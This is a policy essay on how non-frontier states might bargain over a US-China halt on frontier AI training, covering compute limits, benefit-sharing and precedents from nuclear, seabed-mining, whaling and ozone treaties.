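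Using several of these measures at once would hurt much more than using any one of them. But the most effective ones belong largely to countries that rely on the United States for defence. Even Britain's AI Security Institute needs American permission to test American models. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on sending those models to the institute, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

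### What a halt by the two powers would need from everyone else

States without frontier AI have a better bargaining position if the United States and China decide to halt, because the two powers would then need help that other governments could withhold by doing nothing. The halt would depend on those governments refusing to host training that moved abroad, stopping the resale of chips, and admitting inspectors.

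How much help they would need depends on where they set the limit. Reaching the Californian threshold in about three months would take roughly 30,000 chips. Few sites could hold that many, and inspectors could watch all of those sites. The limit in MIRI's draft is a hundredth of that threshold, so about 300 chips could reach it in the same time. Those chips would fill roughly forty standard servers, which a company could put in an ordinary commercial building in almost any country.

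Smugglers have already moved chips on a much larger scale. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If they were all as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips would be enough for more than 400 clusters of that size. Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips in July 2025. A halt would need customs officers in dozens of countries to enforce rules like that for years.

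Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect nearly every state to join a halt led by both powers, and argue that the two could at least suppress other developers' work until it posed no threat. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that a halt doesn't need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter the rest. The team takes seriously the possibility that researchers would move to a country outside the agreement, or that such a country would rush to build superintelligence.

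The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this claim some support. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting in the 1960s, and nearly every other state joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel never did, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived these exceptions, but MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence could kill everybody, whoever controls it.

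For very large runs, MIRI is probably right that most countries would follow the two powers, since few can get tens of thousands of chips if both object. The claim is weaker for small runs, which will produce more capable models as methods improve. Russia would also be hard to coerce. Non-frontier states might therefore do better to bargain over a halt that the powers want than to try to force one. They could make their inspections and customs checks conditional on getting votes in the deciding body, provided they asked together and before the treaty was finished. A single small country that refused would be easier to threaten or buy off.

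### A ban without the nuclear powers

States have already tried to ban a dangerous technology without the countries that have it. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained. Norway, Germany, Canada and most other American allies stayed away from the negotiations. All five of these countries were among the first to sign the AI call, so they may be more willing to act without the United States on AI than they were on nuclear weapons. However, the call requires much less of them than the treaty would have.

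The treaty came into force in January 2021 and had 74 parties by the end of 2025, but it has not led any state to disarm. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to at least 600 in 2025. The nuclear-armed states say the treaty does not bind them, and it has no means of making them comply. The General Assembly's 1969 vote for a moratorium on seabed mining also had no means of enforcement.

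The treaty did affect others. Its parties can't host another country's nuclear weapons, and they have duties to help victims of nuclear use and testing. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons a few months after the treaty was adopted. American pressure against the treaty had mixed results. Sweden voted for the text but decided in 2019 not to sign, after the US defence secretary reportedly warned that signing could harm military cooperation. In October 2020 the United States urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, and none did.

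Unlike the nuclear ban, Amadori and colleagues' agreement would penalize countries that don't join. Those penalties would work only if countries with something to withhold joined, and many of those countries, which depended on American nuclear protection, stayed out of the nuclear ban in 2017. One advantage of banning superintelligence is that nobody has built it yet, so no government would have to give up a weapon it already relies on. But a moral norm that takes decades to spread would be little use if superintelligence were only a few years away.

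### Doubts about middle-power strategies

The policy analyst Anton Leicht has criticised middle-power strategies, and Schwab and colleagues treat his argument as a challenge to the field's account of how action in these countries would affect AI at the frontier. Amadori and colleagues' plan is open to this kind of challenge. Even if twenty governments signed, American companies would still have their chips, and the members would have used up political goodwill that they might need to secure access to AI.

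One possible reply is that the plan's 20 per cent conditions protect early members from much of that cost. A stronger reply is that a coalition can be useful without forcing anyone to stop. If the United States and China later wanted a halt, a group that had already agreed on inspections and voting rules would be in a much better position than 191 governments with no prior agreement.

But governments may lose interest when neither the United States nor China takes part. Middle powers started a series of summits on military AI, and more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the 2023 statement. In 2024 China dropped out, but the total passed 60. In February 2026 neither country endorsed the new text, and only 40 states had done so when RSIS (2026) reported on it, though more may have endorsed it since. RSIS doubts that this makes the summits irrelevant.

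Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, has a different complaint about the Finnish-Norwegian call. He thinks a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing AI and computer-crime laws, he argues, and reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. The EU could do its part without Washington's consent. But these laws would punish a company for what its models did or for breaking safety rules, and would not let the EU stop a training run in California that had harmed nobody yet.

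NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers have to build safety frameworks because both superpowers have chosen competition over cooperation. That may be true, but it shows only that somebody should build these frameworks, and Leicht questions whether middle powers can.

A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies instead use a coalition to pool computing power, energy, talent and data, and build competitive frontier models of their own. It argues that they otherwise face a bad choice between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it. The models would give them something the superpowers might bargain for. But the members would also become frontier states themselves, with investments to protect and less reason to vote for a halt.

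## The view that a halt could lock in inequality, and what states ask for in return

A halt would end any attempt by mid-sized economies to train frontier models, while American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already built. Governments that worry about being held back don't all want the same thing. At the UN in September 2026, Pakistan, Nigeria, India and Argentina gave quite different reasons for doubting calls to restrain AI. None of them was responding to a proposal for a binding halt, so we can only guess how they would vote on one.

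### Four governments and their reasons

Pakistan came closest to accepting restraint. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix record. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely.

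He warned that if a few countries or companies set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back, existing divides would grow and safety would become a way of excluding people from technology. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also reports that he wanted these matters settled in UN forums open to every state. Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, repeated the request in November, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). He added that all states keep a right to use advanced technology for peaceful purposes, according to a Turkish news site's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*.

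Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia" and compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He blamed much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026). The comparison works for misuse, but it leaves out the main reason for a halt, which is that an AI might act against the wishes of whoever holds it. Shettima did not reject international authority in general, and in the same speech he demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with vetoes for as long as vetoes exist.

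India's position conflicts most directly with a halt, because its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models. NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem* reports that he also complained that "market denial" was undermining developing countries' right to industrialise. Earlier that week he had urged other Global South governments not to "accept or legitimise choke points" in supply chains, and said they needed a place in the bodies that decide their future, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar urges Global South*. India has nevertheless joined one group that manages such chokepoints. In February it became the twelfth member of Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI and chip supply chains, according to CircleID's *AI*.

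Argentina objected to advance regulation of AI rather than to inequality between states. President Javier Milei opposes such regulation, whoever does it, and thinks the West should lead AI development, Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026) reports. He wants to attract AI companies with tax breaks and limited liability, and a halt would probably cost him some of that investment. He said that Argentina would stay in multilateral bodies but did not confuse "cooperation with subordination", according to Aries Online's *Milei en la ONU*. A better voting rule might satisfy Pakistan but would do little to change Milei's position.

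### How a training limit freezes a ranking

Suppose a treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, and an Indian company wants to train a model mainly on Indian languages. It plans to copy one of the Llama 3.1 models, which the American company Meta released in July 2024. The number of operations in a training run is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training data). Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for each model.

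| Llama 3.1 model | Operations needed to repeat the training | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.7 times |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 36 times |

The Indian company could repeat only the smallest run, and under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve even that. Meta would keep all three models. Companies with more advanced models would also keep theirs, along with the income from selling access to them.

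Waiting would help the latecomer only if the limit stayed the same. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the company could match the largest Llama 3.1 model within the limit after a little over three years. But MIRI's plan would keep lowering the limit and restrict research into new methods, so the measures that keep a halt safe would also keep latecomers behind.

The company might do better to download the largest of these models, whose weights Meta has published, and train it further. Training it on another 300 billion tokens of Indian text would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is within the limit if inspectors count only the new training. If they also count Meta's original run, the total is far above the limit. Counting only new training would help latecomers adapt existing models, but it would also let the leaders improve their best models in a series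 of steps, each just below the limit.

A limit set at the level of the best existing models would legally allow others to catch up but stop everyone from going further. It would be fairer to India than a limit of 10²⁴ operations, but it would leave a smaller margin of safety as methods improved, and more companies would have models close to the dangerous level. Governments could instead make the leading companies stop running any model trained with more than the permitted computation. That would take useful tools away from people in Lagos as well as San Francisco, and inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

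### Whether the gap would close without a halt

The complaint that a halt could lock in inequality is strongest if latecomers would otherwise catch up. For most countries, the gap seems more likely to widen. Suppose a latecomer has a hundredth of the leader's computing power and both benefit equally from better methods. If the leader's computing power doubles every ten months and the latecomer's stays the same, the leader's advantage grows from 100 times to about 1,200 times in three years. A halt would stop the leader from using that growing advantage to train more capable models.

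A halt would also give existing AI time to spread. The World Bank argued in August 2026 that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on power, connectivity and skills, The Straits Times reports. Halting training in California wouldn't make any of these harder to provide, and a clinic without reliable electricity would lose little if the next frontier model arrived two years late.

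The restrictions around a halt could do more damage than the halt itself. The chip controls in MIRI's draft, for example, could make it harder for a country to use existing models as well as to train new ones.

The argument that a halt would narrow the gap is strong for countries that would never have trained a frontier model, but weaker for India, which might have. It also doesn't address Dar's complaint about a few governments deciding for everyone else, which would still apply if a halt left Pakistan better off.

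In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan asked in 2023 what would follow if Global South governments came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They compared this with the belief that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back growth, which had influenced climate negotiations. Experience with climate policy also suggests that leading states may reject the obvious compromise of exempting latecomers from a halt until they catch up. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for richer countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against joining such an agreement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. An exemption from a training halt would be more dangerous than one from emission cuts, because a single exempt developer could overtake those that had stopped.

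### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organisation around the demand for access. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its mandate is to coordinate a global framework for governing AI and to build up the abilities of developing countries. This account comes from an opinion piece in ECNS (2026), a Chinese state news site, by Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, two academics at Shanghai International Studies University. They do not say what organs the organisation has or how its members vote, and nothing in the mandate they describe would let it order a halt.

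Hao and Liu argue that most developing countries see AI mainly as an opportunity and need affordable computing power, open models and trained people. They also think these countries should have an equal say in the rules. They say China is supplying public goods when it could have sought a monopoly, and that it insists safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off. They point out that 143 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI skills and infrastructure.

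China's offers are more specific than the organisation's mandate. It is offering 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and would set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union. It has also promised to help 30 more countries use Mazu, its AI-assisted warning system for dangerous weather. The columnist Imran Khalid, writing in the Mail & Guardian (2026), sees these offers as a partnership that respects developing countries' independence.

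The training offer of 1,000 places a year is small for its purpose, with fewer than eight for each of the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77. Help with weather warnings could save lives, but it wouldn't give a country the means to train or test an advanced model.

There is also a political motive. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the Global South with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global rules. The message suits governments that do not want strict rules yet. Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, told the Shanghai conference that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

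China's position makes its criticism of exclusion less convincing. It would be one of the two gatekeepers on MIRI's council, and it has used its control over minerals and chip supplies to pressure other countries. Dar praised the Shanghai organisation in the same speech where he warned against fragmented governance, but a body founded by 29 states is far from the universal UN forum he wanted. Its members could still use it to agree on what to ask for in return for supporting a halt, though they might find it hard to make demands of China there.

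### What the states without nuclear weapons received

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known bargain of this kind. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if the country had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member must do without nuclear weapons, however advanced it later becomes. A limit well below the level of existing AI models would similarly separate companies that had already trained models above it from those that hadn't.

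In return, the states without nuclear weapons kept what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the members agreed to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Under Article VI, every member also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, though the article sets no deadline.

Many non-nuclear states think the nuclear powers have not kept this promise. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from around 70,000 in 1986, but all five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have arsenals and China's is growing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

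Non-nuclear states also gave up much of their leverage in 1995. The NPT's initial 25-year term was ending, and its members made the treaty permanent in return for new political commitments, including further work on disarmament. After that, the nuclear powers no longer needed anyone's agreement to keep the treaty in force, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

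In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the promise by suing the nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's authority in such disputes. The court dismissed all three cases in 2016. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court president's casting vote decided that no legal dispute had existed when the case began, so the court never ruled on whether Britain had broken its promise.

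The nuclear powers have a better record on peaceful technology. The IAEA helps developing countries use nuclear methods in cancer treatment, farming and water management. But this help depends largely on voluntary contributions from members, while compulsory contributions fund most of the inspections. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which has kept its nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Other countries had given up nuclear weapons in return for such trade.

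Defenders of the NPT can reply that its main benefit to a non-nuclear state is that its neighbours don't have the bomb either, and that this doesn't depend on American or Russian disarmament. A training halt could be defended in a similar way. It would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the leading states would have to stop training at the same time as everyone else. It would still be unfair because those states would keep their existing models. A promise to share, restrict or retire those models would be the closest equivalent to disarmament, and the NPT's history suggests that the promise should have a deadline.

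India and Pakistan might want more than a promise in return for accepting a halt. Both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they regarded as discriminatory. Argentina made the same complaint and stayed out until 1995, while Nigeria signed in 1968.

### What states could receive, and who could take it back

Proposals for benefit-sharing range from helping countries build their own models to letting them use models built by others. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, call the second approach structured access, in which a developer keeps control of the model and decides who may use it and for what. The table lists other kinds of help.

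| Benefit | Who would control it | Whether a provider could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through the internet | The developer and its government | Yes, within minutes |
| A copy of the model's weights | The recipient | No, though the developer could refuse to supply later versions |
| Time on a foreign data centre | The operator and the host government | Yes, at once |
| Chips in the recipient's country | The recipient, but suppliers control replacements | Gradually, by refusing spare parts and new chips |
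| Money | The donors, or a fund's governing board | Yes, for payments not yet made |
| Training for people | The people trained | No, though a provider could cancel future courses |

Access to AI models over the internet is the cheapest benefit to provide, and it lets the developer watch for misuse. But a government that ran its hospitals on an American model would have to consider Washington's reaction before voting to halt American training. The same problem would affect the cheap access that Forethought wants to offer countries that stay out of frontier training.

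A copy of the weights is much harder to take away, which is a problem for inspectors. Abungu and colleagues warn that people in some Global South countries could produce a dangerous model by training open models further. Chips carry a similar risk, because their owner could use them for a secret training run. Adan and colleagues link this dual use of AI to frontier states' restrictions, and recommend combining wider access with assurances about safety. The recipient's control over weights and chips makes them a more secure benefit, but also makes them harder to reconcile with a halt.

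A possible compromise is to put chips in monitored data centres that the recipient country owns. Ownership matters because a country can host a data centre and have very little say in how the operator uses it. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, complained in September that the Global South could not "simply become a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made elsewhere", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. He also objected to developing countries giving up water, energy and land while most of the profit went abroad.

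Money would let each country choose what it needed. In September, the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a proposed fund for building AI skills and infrastructure. A levy of 1 per cent on private AI investment in the United States and China in 2025 would have raised about $3 billion, or about $25 million each if shared equally among the 118 countries that belonged to none of the initiatives counted in 2024. But a halt would probably reduce AI investment, so a fund financed this way would shrink just as countries gave something up in return for it. Fixed contributions would avoid this.

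Existing promises are mostly voluntary. CircleID criticises the declaration from India's AI summit in February, which nearly 90 countries and organisations signed, for omitting technology transfer and compulsory licensing of models. Under compulsory licensing, a government lets others use an invention without its owner's permission, usually for a fee. This has worked for some medicines because another factory can often make the drug once it has permission. It would be less useful for a secret AI model because a company with a licence would still need the model file.

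### Whether benefits can replace a vote

For some countries, benefits might be worth more than a vote. Reliable AI tools and people trained to use them could improve more lives in Laos than one vote among 193. Cai and Guan make a similar argument about computing power and seats. But these benefits wouldn't protect Laos if the United States and China agreed to raise the training limit recklessly, and that protection is the main reason to want a vote on a halt.

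A vote would not be enough to secure the benefits either. Non-nuclear states have always had a large majority at NPT conferences, including the one in 1995 that made the treaty permanent. An AI conference could demand that an American company share a model, but if the US government refused, the conference's members would need some way to impose consequences.

Developing countries would do better to get some of the benefits before they commit to a halt. Governments could pay into a fund in advance, with donors and recipients having equal votes on how to spend it, as in the ozone treaty's fund. Training courses could start before the treaty took effect. The frontier states would have less reason to delay if other governments withheld their commitments on inspections and chip re-exports until the first payments arrived.

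Making the halt depend on further payments after it began would be dangerous. If the halt lapsed whenever a donor paid late, an American company might be free to resume a dangerous training run because its own government had broken a promise. A donor that paid late could instead lose its vote in the fund or face higher tariffs, while the halt stayed in place.

An arrangement like this might satisfy Pakistan if Pakistan also had a say in the halt, and Nigeria if enough of the money went to Nigerian engineers and companies. India would probably care more about a limit high enough to allow its own models than about a payment. Milei might reject the whole arrangement, but Argentina could stay out without much danger to anyone as long as nobody there could get enough chips for a large training run.

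## Whether leading powers obey bodies they do not control

A promise to share benefits, or a halt on training, is worth little if the United States and China can break it when it becomes inconvenient. Any body with authority over both, except a council of just those two, could make a decision that one of them had voted against. Nobody has yet tried this with AI, but in four older cases most states tried to restrain a few that had strong reasons to carry on: atomic energy in 1946, seabed mining, whaling, and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

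### Atomic energy, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The UN had just created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada. The American representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the authority's controls were working.

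Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties, including those against itself. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a government that seized an atomic plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

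The Soviet Union could count on very few votes. On 30 December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's rule by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable, records the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko's objections that the report left the control system outside the Security Council, that removing the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

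Gromyko was blunter the following March. He said the majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). The Soviet Union was indeed outvoted in November 1948, when the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to six.

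The Soviet Union lost nothing by abstaining, because the report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. By early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International control*, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet Union would probably have refused the Baruch Plan even under a different voting rule. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he wanted the inspectors inside the Security Council system, where he could block any action on what they found.

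The order of the steps was a further obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to give up much of its own. If the process broke down halfway, the Americans would have lost little, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". They also think the formal veto was probably strategically worthless, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war. The Soviet counter-proposal was just as lopsided. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and left each government to punish violations under its own laws.

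For AI, the lesson of the case is more about trust than voting rules. The Soviet Union would not let its rival's friends judge a programme it considered vital. The United States never had to show that it would obey a body it did not control, because it offered to give up its veto in a commission where nine other members supported it. It could not expect such a reliable majority today, as the vote on the UN's AI panel showed.

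### Seabed mining

Potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1960s, companies in a few rich countries began working out how to collect the lumps. Most countries had no such companies and wanted mining to wait for international rules.

In 1969 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2574 D, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed*, by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. It declared that states and companies must not exploit the seabed beyond national waters until an international regime existed. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan all voted against it.

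This is probably the closest precedent for a universal conference that orders a training halt, and it had almost no effect on the states it was aimed at. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. American companies kept exploring, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to license them. No commercial mine opened, but that was mainly because metal from mines on land was cheaper.

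The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the idea into a treaty, with an International Seabed Authority to license mining. Ronald Reagan refused to sign because of the mining rules, as the legal scholar Bernard Oxman recounts in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*. The treaty limited production, obliged companies to share technology, and let three-quarters of the members change the mining rules for everyone at a later conference. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The Authority was about to come into existence without most of the countries that could mine.

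The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) therefore dropped the production limits, the compulsory sharing of technology and the threat of amendment by a three-quarters majority. It also changed who could block decisions in the Authority's 36-member Council. Four members come from the largest consumers of the minerals, four from the largest investors in seabed mining and four from the main exporters. Developing states form another group. If the Council can't reach consensus, it can decide most matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, unless a majority of any group objects. Three members of the investor group can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 Council members support.

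The Nixon administration first proposed the idea of separate groups in 1970, according to UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about whether the United States should join the convention. The 1994 text also keeps a seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention came into force, which was the United States. In UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, supporters argue that nobody could impose a substantive obligation on the United States without its consent. Mining regulations need consensus in the Council, so any one member can block them.

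A company's mining plan also goes through by default once the Authority's expert commission recommends it. To stop the plan, the Council must reject it, normally within 60 days, by two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in every group. An AI council with the same rule could hardly ever stop a training run that its experts had cleared.

These concessions won over nearly everyone. Germany, Japan, France, China, Britain and Russia had all joined by the end of 1997. The United States signed the new agreement on 29 July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that October, as the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) records. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

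The lack of weighted voting, which Forethought's rough notes give as the reason for the American absence, seems at best half the explanation, because the Council's groups gave the United States and its allies much of what weighted votes would have given them. American opponents distrusted the body itself. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* presents their worry that members of an obscure UN body might trade votes unpredictably. An AI treaty would face the same obstacle. Even if other governments redesigned a council to suit an American president, 34 senators could still keep the United States out by defeating the treaty.

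In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining under the 1980 law, including in areas the Authority regards as its own. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. In January 2026 the responsible American agency changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

The Authority can't stop this, but its members have some leverage. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals mined outside its system, which could make the metal harder to sell or process abroad. The Metals Company's subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, could also lose their exploration contracts with the Authority. The company may care about these risks even if its government does not.

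### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission started as a group of whaling countries, under a treaty signed in 1946. Its members can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority of those voting for or against. A government can exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days.

In the decade to 1982, the International Whaling Commission more than doubled in size, and most of the new members had no commercial whaling to protect. On 23 July 1982, its members voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The moratorium needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it passed with one to spare. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union, Iceland, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against it.

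Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected, so the moratorium did not legally apply to them. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but the other three did most of the world's remaining commercial whaling. If nothing more had happened, the vote would have achieved fairly little.

The moratorium on commercial whaling achieved more because the United States sided with the majority. An American law required the government to cut the fishing rights in American waters of any country that undermined the whaling treaty by at least half. The fish that Japanese boats caught there were worth far more than Japan's entire whale catch. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the moratorium, and it ended commercial whaling in 1988.

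The threat then lost its force because American boats were taking over the same fishing grounds, and by 1988 Japan had no quota left there to lose. Japan had meanwhile begun whaling under a clause that lets governments issue permits for scientific research, and it sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled by twelve votes to four in 2014 that Japan's main Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan cancelled that programme, started a new one the next year and told the court that it would no longer accept its jurisdiction over disputes about marine life.

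Pro- and anti-whaling states both kept recruiting sympathetic members to the International Whaling Commission, Japan partly with aid, but Japan never got close to the three-quarters majority it needed to lift the moratorium on commercial whaling. In September 2018 it lost a vote on resuming commercial whaling by 41 to 27. It left the commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial hunting in its own waters the next day, though it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Norway, which never withdrew its objection to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and is still a member.

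Even so, the moratorium greatly reduced whaling. Commercial whalers were killing more than 10,000 whales a year around the time of the vote, and a decade later the total, including research catches, was a few hundred. Japan, a rich and influential country, officially gave up commercial whaling for 31 years although it wanted to continue. But whaling was a tiny part of Japan's economy, and the pressure to stop came from the United States, an ally that Japan depended on for its defence. No country has similar leverage over the United States or China.

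### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the best example of powerful states accepting rules that other states could formally change against their will. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers. They must first try to agree. If they failed, the original text let them decide by a two-thirds majority, provided that majority accounted for at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals, which protected the biggest users. In 1990 the members replaced the consumption test, and a decision now needs two-thirds of those voting, including more than half of the developing countries and more than half of the others. A faster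 phase-out takes effect six months after official notice, without ratification. A government can't exempt itself by objecting, as it can under the whaling convention, and can avoid the change only by leaving the treaty.

The United States is one of about fifty members in the richer group and could not block a decision alone. China, which is in the developing group, couldn't either. Neither has been outvoted, because the members have adopted every such change by consensus and have never needed the double majority. The rule may still have helped, since a government that knows it could lose a vote has more reason to compromise, but there is no way to tell how much.

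The economics mattered at least as much. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimate, cutting CFCs would have been worth it for the United States even if no other country had joined.

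China and India had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol and stayed out at first. They joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Seven developing and seven richer countries run the fund, and neither group can outvote the other. Developing countries also got an extra ten years for the main phase-out. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave hesitant governments another reason to join.

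The few occasions when obeying the Montreal Protocol was expensive are more useful for thinking about AI. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members adopted a decision on its breach over its objection, and restricted its exports. Russia closed its factories at the end of 2000, with money from the World Bank and foreign donors. Rich countries were also supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that strawberry and tomato growers used to clear pests from soil, by 2005. The United States asked for exemptions, and for that year the other members allowed American farmers more than a third of the amount they had used in 1991.

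In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had agreed to stop making, were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Outsiders had found a violation inside China without asking permission to enter, and the government acted on it. However, the factories were small and illegal, so Beijing had no reason to protect them, whereas it would have a reason to protect a leading Chinese AI company.

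### What separated success from failure

The table compares the four cases with a training halt that bound both frontier states.

| | Atomic energy | Seabed mining | Whaling | Ozone | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the states under restraint | Very high | Low so far, but uncertain | Low | Low for most | Very high |
| Substitutes | None | Mines on land | Other food | New chemicals | Existing models, in part |
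| Ways out | Security Council veto | Never joining | Objection, research permits, leaving | Exemptions, leaving | Depends on the treaty |
| Payments to join | Peaceful atomic technology | A share of mining income | None in the treaty | A fund for poorer members | Little that either power needs |
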